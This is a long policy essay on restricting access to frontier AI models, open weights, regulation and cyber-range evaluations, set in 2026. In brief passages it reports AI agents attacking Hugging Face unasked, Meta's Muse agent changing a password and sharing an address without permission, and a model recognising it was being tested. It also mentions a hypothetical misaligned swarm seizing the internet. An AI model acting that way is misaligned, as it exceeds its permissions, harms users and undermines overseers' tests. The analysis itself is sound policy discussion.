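Anthropic's case starts with the claim that attackers can use a newly found flaw faster than defenders can fix it. Suppose Kestrel finds a flaw in a hospital's record system. An attacker can use it that afternoon. The supplier has to confirm the flaw, then write and test a patch, and the hospital has to install the patch on every machine. If everyone gets Kestrel on the same day, attackers have the advantage until that work is finished.

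A restricted release gives the supplier a head start. Let R be the number of weeks needed to repair the flaw, H the head start that the lab gives defenders, and L the time until some other developer releases a comparable model without safeguards. The hospital remains exposed for

R − min(H, L) weeks,

or not at all if this is negative. With a repair time of twenty weeks and a head start of twelve, the exposure is eight weeks. If another developer publishes an equally capable model after five weeks, it rises to fifteen, however long Kestrel's owner goes on restricting access. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of Mythos's class within six to twelve months. On that estimate, restricting Mythos could only buy time. A hospital that never installs its patches gains nothing from a head start of any length.

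Safeguards also take time to build, and they are unusually difficult to build in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders ask for the same things. A classifier strict enough to stop an attacker from probing a hospital's login page may also stop the hospital's own IT staff from testing it. Anthropic planned to try its new safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model, where mistakes would do less harm.

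On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for general release. Seven days later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article on the partisan site Freedom Bunker, describes Fable 5 as a Mythos-class model. Either the safeguards were nearly finished when Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built them, or the company accepted a lower standard than the one it had just described.

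The episode bears on Altman's fear that temporary restrictions become permanent. The public got a powerful model fairly quickly, since Anthropic released Fable 5 nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview (the US government later ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5). But in November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and kept Claude Mythos 5.2 for vetted organisations, so some of the most dangerous abilities stayed restricted, with no announced end date.

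A release is also only partly reversible. Amodei wants regulators to be able to have unsafe releases reversed, but if a hosted model were withdrawn, people would still have any attacks it had already written. This is a reason to test models before release rather than rely on withdrawing them afterwards.

The last premise is that delay costs less than disaster. Anthropic puts the global cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year, while admitting that the figure is hard to estimate. Suppose an unrestricted release raised this by 10% for six months. The 10% is invented, but the extra harm would then be

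0.10 × $500 billion × 0.5 = $25 billion.

The public loses only the difference between the withheld model and the best one it can already use, and only while the delay lasts. A programmer without Mythos Preview in April still had Claude Opus 4.6. The benefit of a short delay outweighs this loss, but the case for delay weakens each month because the most serious flaws get fixed while the public continues to miss out.

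Amodei's own hopes for AI are a reason to avoid long delays. He expects it to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and in his September essay he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Glasswing kept Mythos Preview from biologists as well as from people who would misuse it. If models of this class speed up medicine as much as he believes, a long delay would also lead to deaths, though nobody could identify which people died because of it.

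### Limiting access and slowing development

Restricting access to models and slowing their development are separate measures, and a lab can take either without the other. Anthropic has asked for both, in different texts. Limiting access addresses misuse, while slower development gives researchers more time to prevent a loss of control.

In September, Elon Musk responded to Amodei that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If labs did this, they would have ever stronger models while the public's fell further behind, which is close to what Altman fears.

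The April announcement of Glasswing is entirely about access. It contains no request for slower training, and it argues that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI.

In early June, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, the head of the company's research institute, discussed a coordinated pause in AI development that would give society and alignment research time to catch up. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that labs would need ways to verify that their rivals had slowed, so that nobody could use the agreement to get ahead in secret.

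Amodei's essay of the same month, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes that the government should control release. He had supported regulation before, and cites his July 2023 testimony to the US Senate. But he writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore backed laws requiring developers to disclose their tests and safety procedures. He concluded from Mythos that disclosure was no longer enough.

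He now wanted rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model if any of these risks was unacceptable.

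Under the June proposal, a public authority would use outside tests to decide whether to block a model, whereas under Glasswing, Anthropic itself assessed the danger of Mythos Preview and chose who received it. An aviation regulator that finds an aircraft unsafe grounds it for everyone, rather than letting the manufacturer choose which airlines may fly it.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks companies to improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. First, AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which could let progress outrun the people trying to understand it. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test without being asked to. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked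 computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

He says he did not support a slowdown in 2023, when many people called for one, because the models of that time could not deceive or act on their own to any serious degree. He thinks studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangerous behaviour of later models. Current models do show such behaviour, and he believes an extra year or two of research on them, before AI reaches critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the danger.

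His plan has three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. None of the steps restricts who may use a finished model. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. The essay links to an open letter by employees of several labs that also uses the phrase "pacing the frontier" as its name. Signatories include OpenAI's head of safety and researchers at Google, so the idea had support among people with no obvious reason to help Anthropic sell its products.

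The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), combines limits on access with limits on development. Amodei still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might then develop powerful AI first. He proposes five principles for frontier AI legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally. Government or licensed testers would examine the models, and a regulator could block internal training and use as well as public release. Outside evaluators would work within the companies. Models would have to meet safety and security standards matched to their abilities before they could be trained or released, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

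The remaining principle would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days after training a substantially more capable model before using it to improve the next one. This restricts the lab more than its customers, because a company could in principle offer Kestrel to the public while its own researchers were still forbidden to use it to improve Kestrel's successor.

Anthropic is trying a shorter version of this rule, with a 14-day wait and an exemption for safety and security research. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models, as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. According to Freedom Bunker, the release pause will last until the company gets better at detecting misuse.

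In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks Amodei to be clearer about whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country took part. The fear of authoritarian states is a reason not to pause alone, but it doesn't apply to a pause that includes them. Amodei's other reasons, that AI will bring great benefits and that careful people can build it safely, would still apply. Mowshowitz finds little argument for the second.

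### Does Anthropic want a single lab in charge?

None of these texts proposes the single-lab arrangement that Altman called unacceptable. In April Anthropic wrote that it eventually wanted users to deploy Mythos-class models safely at scale, and suggested an independent body might take over the security work in the medium term. In June it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Amodei's essay of January 2026 even counted AI companies among the dangers, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

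Anthropic's account of its purpose also assumes that it has competitors. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which one company shows that a cautious practice works and others copy it. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then take more interest in it. He concedes that this works better when Anthropic leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field. That belief gives Anthropic a reason to stay ahead, even if it never wants to be the only lab.

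### Fear as marketing, and the shortage of chips

Some critics think Anthropic warns about its products to make them sound impressive. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the blogger Alberto noted that some readers saw the September essay as a "marketing ploy ahead of the IPO", though he himself took Amodei's worries at face value.

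The accusation is fairly weak as a claim about Mythos Preview's abilities, because outsiders can check what Anthropic said. The developers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux patched the flaws it described. For many flaws that were still unpatched, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document without revealing its contents. When Anthropic later publishes the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had the details in April.

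Evidence about the motive is less clear. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus in late October that it had postponed training a new model by more than a month to protect against the theft of model weights. On 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei presented the delay as part of pacing the frontier. He also cited weight security, so the accounts are compatible, but the later one is more flattering. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. He has also said that Anthropic probably gave up much of a lead of several months by holding back the Mythos models. That would be a lot to give up for publicity, but a company can lose sales on one model and still gain a reputation that helps it sell the next, and Anthropic's share sale was the largest on record.

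David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, argued that if Amodei really believes frontier AI could end humanity, he has no business running Anthropic. Amodei answers that other people would build the technology anyway, so a careful developer can do more good by taking part. His position is coherent, though someone who simply wanted to run an AI company could give the same answer.

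A more mundane suspicion is that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve Mythos Preview to the public and used safety as an excuse. The terms of Glasswing are consistent with this. After the free credits, participants pay $125 per million tokens the model writes. At that price, $100 million buys 800 billion tokens, which is a lot for 50 organisations but would give a billion people only 800 tokens each, or about a page of text.

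But a company short of chips can raise its prices or make people queue. It doesn't need to choose customers by how many people would suffer if someone hacked them. Anthropic's stated reason, the cyber risk, better explains its choice of partners. The flaws in Linux were dangerous whether or not Anthropic was short of chips, though a shortage might have made the decision to restrict release easier. The later release of Fable 5 fits either explanation, since Anthropic could have acquired more chips or better safeguards in the meantime.

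### Rules that protect incumbents

Some critics allege regulatory capture, in which established companies shape regulation to keep competitors out. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, said that rules aimed at labs with large legal teams would let those labs write the rules and shut others out. He added that Amodei had worried about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. The Chinese newspaper Global Times similarly accused Amodei of wanting "regulatory monopolies" that would preserve American dominance.

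Anthropic replies that its proposals bind only frontier developers. Amodei has written that the company tried to limit collateral damage by exempting smaller firms that are unlikely to build frontier models. He cites California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, whose requirements, according to Lawfare, depend on a company having at least $500 million in annual revenue. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's federal framework sets thresholds by computing power, revenue and research spending.

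Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether revenue thresholds spare them. The exemption also does least for companies trying to become frontier developers, which regulatory capture would hurt most. They would have to meet the full requirements just as they became serious rivals. Outside evaluations and secure computing clusters cost a large lab a small share of its budget, but a newcomer a much larger one. The reply is therefore convincing about small companies that intend to stay away from the frontier, but much less convincing about ambitious ones.

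Other parts of the proposal are odd choices for a company trying to protect its position. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would hurt the leaders most, because a company just below the threshold could use the time to catch up. Amodei says that American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Firms that seek regulation for their own benefit usually want federal law to override state rules, and they want compliance to protect them from lawsuits. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, whereas OpenAI wants it to replace state rules on the same risks. He also says that a company that obeys the regulations should still be open to lawsuits for harm caused by carelessness.

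Amodei agrees with Karpf that self-regulation by large technology companies isn't enough. He would limit the regulator to defined risks, with protections against political favouritism. Mowshowitz supports most of the plan but doubts that it would bind anyone who wanted to evade it, since a company could satisfy the law with a risk report that gave the regulator little information. He also thinks the labs haven't given embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because the labs have trade secrets to protect.

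## The case for open weights

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about who should use the most capable models, but both keep those models on their own computers. Supporters of open weights object to this because a company can later change even generous terms, whereas someone who has downloaded a model can keep running it.

### What a hosted service leaves with the company

A company can withdraw a hosted model from people who have done nothing wrong. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to block non-Americans from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Screening users was so complicated that Anthropic took both models offline, according to Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*. Haitham Mengad, co-founder of a music start-up that used Fable, said he only realised how much he depended on it when it disappeared, and compared it to a drug. Soon afterwards OpenAI agreed to let the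 government approve every customer for GPT-5.6.

The company can also alter a hosted model without telling anyone. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* describes a policy under which Anthropic could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. Users of a hosted model can't easily check whether it has changed, while a downloaded model stays the same until its owner changes it.

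Safeguards on hosted models sometimes block legitimate users. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to use hosted models for its forensic analysis, but their safeguards blocked the work. It then ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own systems, as the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* recounts.

Privacy and price matter to more people. Meta's policies let it train its systems on nearly every interaction with its AI service, although it has added an incognito mode, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). If you run a model on your own machine, its developer sees nothing. Open models are also cheap. *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026) cites a report by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, which found that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work and about 4% of the revenue. On those figures,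 closed models bring in about twelve times as much for the same amount of work. The difference in cost to users is smaller, because people who run a model on their own hardware pay for chips and electricity instead.

Few people own hardware that can run a large open model, so most would still use it through a service, but they could choose which one. At least seven companies offer Meta's largest open-weight model, for example. If one doubles its price or drops the model, a customer can get the same model from another, which nobody can do with Fable 5.

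### Kimi K3 and the July letter

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that anyone could download for free. It came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open models to prevent a crippling cyberattack and protect the American lead. On 22 July the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies signed a letter of protest. They cited a survey of founders in Y Combinator's network, nearly half of whom used open-weight models in their products.

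Two days later a group of larger companies published "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Most of the letter is about economics. Its signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. They expect competition to lower costs and spread the gains from AI. They also want customers to be able to keep their own data, adapt a model to their needs and avoid dependence on one supplier.

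The signatories concede that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', and that many teams can find and repair weaknesses in an open model. They add that closed models can also fail or be compromised, sometimes in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that each is a single point of failure if society relies on only a few. They conclude that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security".

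They ask policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, to fund shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) but accept that targeted laws should deal with unlawful copying of closed models.

The letter does not commit its signatories to publishing anything, so OpenAI could sign it without releasing the weights of GPT-6 Astra. It also discusses cyberattacks but not biological weapons, where its claim about defenders is hardest to support.

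The letter gained signatories over time. The first version, preserved as Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and Mozilla. Krikorian gives 35. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026) puts the number at 77 by 27 July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 on 2 August, and on 3 August Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reported more than 270. Anthropic did not sign the letter, while OpenAI, Google and Amazon joined after the first version.

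### Whom can a lab cut off?

In 2023, Dario Amodei told Congress that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path", since nobody can monitor the abuse of a published model or revoke access to it. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, replies that a lab can revoke access only for its own customers, because that power comes from its contract with them. The people Amodei fears, he writes, "were never customers". They can pick from two million open models on Hugging Face, and most of the labs that publish the strongest ones, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and Moonshot, are largely beyond the US government's reach.

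He is right about anything that open models can already do. If a free model can find the flaw in a hospital's record system, Kestrel's owner protects nobody by closing an attacker's account. But if only Kestrel can find the flaw, the attacker has to become a customer or steal the weights, so the lab's power to close accounts offers some protection. This was roughly the situation in cybersecurity in July, because Kimi K3 trailed the leading Western models by a wide margin on cyber benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

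Krikorian's argument therefore gets stronger as the open-model lag shrinks, and the lag can differ from one ability to another. The argument gives a lab little reason to publish a model that is well ahead of the open ones, because publishing it would remove the lag and the lab's ability to revoke anyone's access.

Krikorian doesn't think open weights are enough to make customers independent. Much also depends on the harness, the software around the model that determines what it can access, remember and do. With different harnesses, the same open model can run a nurse-advice line or a scam-call operation. He compares users of closed harnesses to farmers who bought their tractors while the manufacturer kept control of the software. A company that downloads a model but keeps years of records in someone else's harness would still find it hard to switch to another harness.

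### More people to find mistakes

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks and build biological weapons, but he disagrees that this is a reason to concentrate it in a few labs. "Safety is error correction," he writes, and he argues that medicine and aviation became safer because people could openly challenge assumptions and discover mistakes. He thinks that if a few labs decide who may work on the best models and what research those people may do, fewer people will be able to notice what the labs have missed.

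Konwinski proposes a research commons where scientists from many institutions could work on frontier AI without joining a private lab. It would need engineers, access to state-of-the-art models, computing power on the scale of a frontier lab, public and philanthropic money, and contributions from companies. He doesn't expect its budget to match the largest labs', but he hopes that having less money would lead researchers to designs, alignment techniques and evaluations that the labs overlook. He says he isn't asking for unconditional openness.

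The comparison with aviation also shows a gap in Konwinski's argument. Open weights help people find faults in a model, but regulators cannot stop the use of every downloaded copy until engineers fix a fault, the way they can ground aircraft.

The comparison with open-source software, which the July signatories rely on, has a similar weakness. A programmer who notices a bug can usually find the faulty line and rewrite it, but someone who discovers that a large model gives dangerous answers may have no idea which of its billions of numbers to change.

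A commons could also let several thousand researchers study Kestrel's weights without letting everyone download them. Konwinski's point about finding errors is a convincing argument for many more independent researchers, but it doesn't by itself show that a lab should publish its most dangerous model.

### Meta and the balance of power

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, makes a more ambitious argument in the company's *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026. He writes that safety depends on a balance of power, so the safest course is to give everyone superintelligence. One person with a superintelligent lawyer could win in court while being in the wrong, but he thinks justice would be fairer than it is now if everyone had one. One person with a superintelligence for cybersecurity could break into almost anything, but if everyone had it, they would use it to secure their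 systems. Defenders would also get more out of the same model than criminals, because they would have more computing power.

The lawyer example works because a trial has a judge and gives both sides time to prepare. An attacker needs to find only one flaw in a hospital's security, while the hospital has to fix them all. Defenders may well have more computing power in total, but a small hospital could easily have less than the gang attacking it. The idea of balance is even less convincing for biology, because one person's ability to make a pathogen doesn't cancel out another's.

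Zuckerberg thinks the most dangerous path is for labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. He also rejects aligning AI to a single set of values, and wants each person's agent to share that person's goals, within legal and safety limits. That would make assistants less likely to lecture their users. But an agent that shares a burglar's goals is a danger to everyone else unless the limits restrain it, and a burglar who downloads the model can remove those limits.

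Much of what he proposes doesn't require open weights. He wants to offer billions of people free personal agents, which would mostly run as a Meta service. That could spread AI's abilities very widely, but Meta would be able to withdraw them. He promises a private mode in which even Meta can't see a user's information, and says the company will resume releasing "some" open-source models.

The first was Muse Glimmer, which Meta released on the day of the essay. It has 30 billion parameters and a permissive licence, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), and Meta designed the family to run on a laptop, according to Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026). In October Meta released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and which the company claims is the most powerful open-weight model from any American company. According to Mint's *Meta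 wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026), Meta gave the model extra safety training because other people could modify it, and said it passed the company's release criteria. Zuckerberg promises in his essay that Meta's independent directors will approve such criteria and review whether each release meets them.

Meta's best-known safety delay involved a personal agent, also called Muse, rather than either of these models. The agent operates apps and software for its user. Zuckerberg wrote on 15 September that Meta had delayed it for several months to work on safety and security, and had not waited for other companies to do the same. ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) carried the post in full.

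The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent* gave a less flattering account of how the delay ended. Three people with knowledge of an August meeting said that Zuckerberg, worried about a start-up's rival agent, declared Muse ready despite the risks. In a recent test, it had changed a user's password without permission. Meta released Muse on 8 September and denied that pressure from the start-up had led to the release. Muse later gave a user's address to a seller without permission. Because Meta runs the service, it can correct a fault like that for everyone, which it couldn't do for Muse Spark Open.

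### What publication makes permanent

Suppose Kestrel's owner tests it for six months, adds good safeguards and publishes the weights. The classifiers and account checks stay on the company's servers. Once a skilled user has undone the refusal training, people without that skill can use the altered copy.

The lab also can't see what people do with downloaded copies of Kestrel. If a criminal used the hosted version to attack a hundred hospitals, the lab might notice the pattern, close the account, warn the hospitals and improve its safeguards. If the criminal used a downloaded copy, the lab would learn about the attacks from the news, if at all.

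Once a lab releases a model's weights, it can't take them back if its tests missed a danger. The lab also has to anticipate what the model could do later, because users will train it further and connect it to better tools. A model that can't break into a realistic network in 2026 may be able to do so in 2028 with software that nobody has written yet.

Tests can also mislead when a model recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an independent testing group, found more signs of this evaluation awareness in the earlier, hosted Muse Spark than in any model it had studied before. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* says this affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them related to dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch. That is fairly reassuring about Muse Spark, but it would be much less so about a model like Kestrel if the lab could not withdraw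 it. The report also counts deployment safeguards among the reasons the hosted model's catastrophic risks were acceptable, and a downloaded copy doesn't come with those safeguards.

In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei explained why the company hadn't signed the July letter. He agreed with much of the letter, including its claims about access, competition and customers' control. But he doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly weaponise a virus using widely available materials, while developing a defence would take years even in the best case.

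Zuckerberg answers that people have been able to synthesise harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused a major problem. He would control dangerous materials, speed up the development of cures, and change strategy if harmful examples emerge. The first two measures make sense whatever labs release. But that historical record mostly covers people who needed scarce expertise, which a strong model might supply. Waiting for harmful examples is also a much better policy for hosted models, which a lab can still restrict afterwards, than for open ones.

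Supporters of open weights reply that closed models are dangerous too. A closed lab's agents attacked Hugging Face, and thieves could steal a closed model's weights, leaving its owner unable to monitor or withdraw the stolen copy. These are good reasons not to assume that closed models are safe, but publishing Kestrel would make it available to every criminal group, whereas a theft might give it to just one.

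The reply about defenders is better. A lab that gives Kestrel only to chosen organisations has to know in advance who will need it, and it can't identify every small hospital or volunteer programmer. Publishing the weights would give all of them access, but it would give attackers access too. Whether this helps on balance depends on how quickly defenders can fix the vulnerabilities they find, and Project Glasswing's experience suggests that fixing them takes longer than finding them.

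### Would a ban help?

Someone can believe that open models are dangerous and still think that a ban by one country would achieve little. Amodei's view is close to this. He thinks open weights potentially carry more risk than closed ones, but he opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese models because the people who would misuse a model are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Under such a ban, a terrorist could still download Kimi K3. The July letter argues both against restrictions and for the safety of openness, and evidence for the first claim is easy to mistake for evidence for the second.

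A ban on publishing powerful models in the United States would be different from a ban on using foreign ones. Suppose n labs could each build a dangerous model, and each has a probability p of wrongly judging it safe and publishing it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If ten labs each have a 10% chance of publishing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one does is about 65%. If five of the labs are American and the law stops all five, it falls to about 41%. But if the five foreign labs are less cautious and each has a 30% chance of publishing, the ban only reduces the total from about 90% to 83%. These numbers are invented, and the labs' mistakes wouldn't be independent, because labs can learn from each other's tests. The example still shows that such a ban could do some good, though how much depends heavily on what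 other countries' labs do. The ban's weakness doesn't make a published model any safer.

Chinese labs may stop publishing their best models. In July, Xi Jinping called both for encouraging open source and for ensuring "security and controllability" (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). In October, the Chinese government proposed export controls on some AI technologies. The draft's thresholds for models include 10²⁶ training operations, at least two trillion parameters, and a place among the world's top ten (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the size threshold. Some hosted services would remain exempt. If China adopted these rules and stopped new frontier releases, it would be much harder to argue that American restraint is pointless because China will publish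 anyway.

By mid-October the US government had not imposed a blanket ban. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes a mix of procurement bans, technical defences against distillation and efforts to strengthen American open models. Amodei would instead apply the mandatory testing he already supports to both open and closed models. He acknowledges that testing would work only if it were global, so it also depends on foreign cooperation. He thinks China might agree to limited measures against biological weapons out of self-interest.

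### Who stands to gain

Many of the companies that signed the July letter make money from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Microsoft and Google sell access to them. Replit, which builds programming tools on other companies' models, welcomed the pressure that Chinese models put on prices. Forlini suspects that OpenAI mainly wanted to stop the government from deciding which models companies can offer.

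Meta also benefits. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* described the future in Zuckerberg's essay as primarily good for Meta. The licence for Muse Spark Open gives some support to this view. Companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue need a separate agreement with Meta before they can sell access to the model, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. DeepSeek's licences have no such limit. Meta can't monitor copies of the model, but it can still influence what large hosts charge.

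Anthropic has the opposite interest, because free models make it harder to charge high prices for Claude. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition and said this had never been his goal. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models. This could be consistent with Amodei's public position, since he openly supports measures against industrial-scale distillation, which would mostly affect Chinese labs. The reported lobbying is more awkward for OpenAI, which had signed a letter asking the government to hold back.

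## Does restricting access reduce misuse?

Most people in this dispute agree that a powerful model could help criminals, but they disagree about how much a lab achieves by withholding its own model when attackers can use others. Restricting Kestrel reduces misuse only if attackers can't get the same ability elsewhere for long enough to matter, and only if defenders don't lose more from the restriction than attackers do.

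### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm people would do with a model beyond what they would do without it. Suppose gangs break into 100 hospitals a year with the tools they already have, and would break into 130 if they could also use a new model called Kestrel. The marginal risk of releasing Kestrel is 30 break-ins a year, even if the gangs would use it in all 130. If an equally good free model appears after four months, keeping Kestrel private for the whole year prevents only about 10 of those 30 break-ins. And if hospitals' own staff would have used a public Kestrel to prevent 15 break-ins in those four months, the restriction leads to about five more break-ins overall.

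Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in 2025, it trained them to be as good at biology as possible, found that another open model already scored about as well, and concluded that publication would add little to the danger. This reasoning is sensible for a single release, but each release also raises the baseline for the next one. If ten successive models each make attackers 5% more successful, every developer can truthfully call its contribution small, but attackers end up 63% more successful than at the start.

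### Attacks on simulated networks

Some of the best public evidence on cyberattacks comes from The Last Ones, a simulated company network built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), with about 20 machines in four sections. A model starts with access to the network and has 100 million tokens to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

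AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. That version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had finished.

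The improvement between the two versions could partly be luck, because each made only ten attempts. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with 26% to 88%. The cyber range is also easier than most real targets, because AISI planted a route through it, nobody defends it, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alerts. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

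The same tests suggest that Anthropic's restriction kept less from attackers than it first appears. GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI released it on 23 April, according to a table by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. That was sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. However, the version of GPT-5.5 that customers got had safeguards, which an attacker would have had to get around.

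In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot was about to publish. CAISI (2026) reported that it finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, but didn't need to do so for Kimi K3 because its safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack.

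A success rate of one in ten offers little protection when attempts are cheap. AISI estimated that a full-length run with GLM-5.2, another Chinese open model, cost about $46, so ten runs at that price would cost about $460. On a real network, though, each failed attempt might alert somebody.

By December the best models could do much more. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a cyber range with stronger security and no planted attack route. Models started on a machine with no passwords for the network and had to gain administrative control of a research department's Windows systems. OpenAI's two Astra models succeeded in every run they completed, without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

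Zero Energy still lacked security staff who might have noticed an intruder. AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than intended. Irregular, which tests models for labs, reached a more limited conclusion in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. It found that attackers could use the model to pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

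AISI disabled the models' safeguards for this test too, so the result shows what a thief could do with stolen weights, or what a user could do after completely defeating the safeguards. It is much weaker evidence of what someone could do with an ordinary account. But the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol shows that keeping the newest abilities from attackers can deny them something that a slightly older model doesn't provide.

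### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker has to find a flaw in a system and then write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something the system's owner doesn't want. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the evidence on each ability and found that Mythos Preview was a large advance in writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws was less clear.

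The start-up AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. If so, those models could already help attackers with part of the job. But recognising a flaw in a given piece of code is easier than finding it somewhere in an operating system, so this claim doesn't show that the small models could have replaced Mythos Preview.

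Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, provides stronger evidence. Its maintainers had reportedly already checked the code with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one more flaw, of low severity, along with four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems to a "more advanced degree" than earlier tools had. But few programs are checked as much as curl, so Mythos Preview may have had more to find in others.

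Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. The rise may reflect Mythos Preview's ability, but Anthropic was also paying for a great deal of searching at the time. Epoch points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

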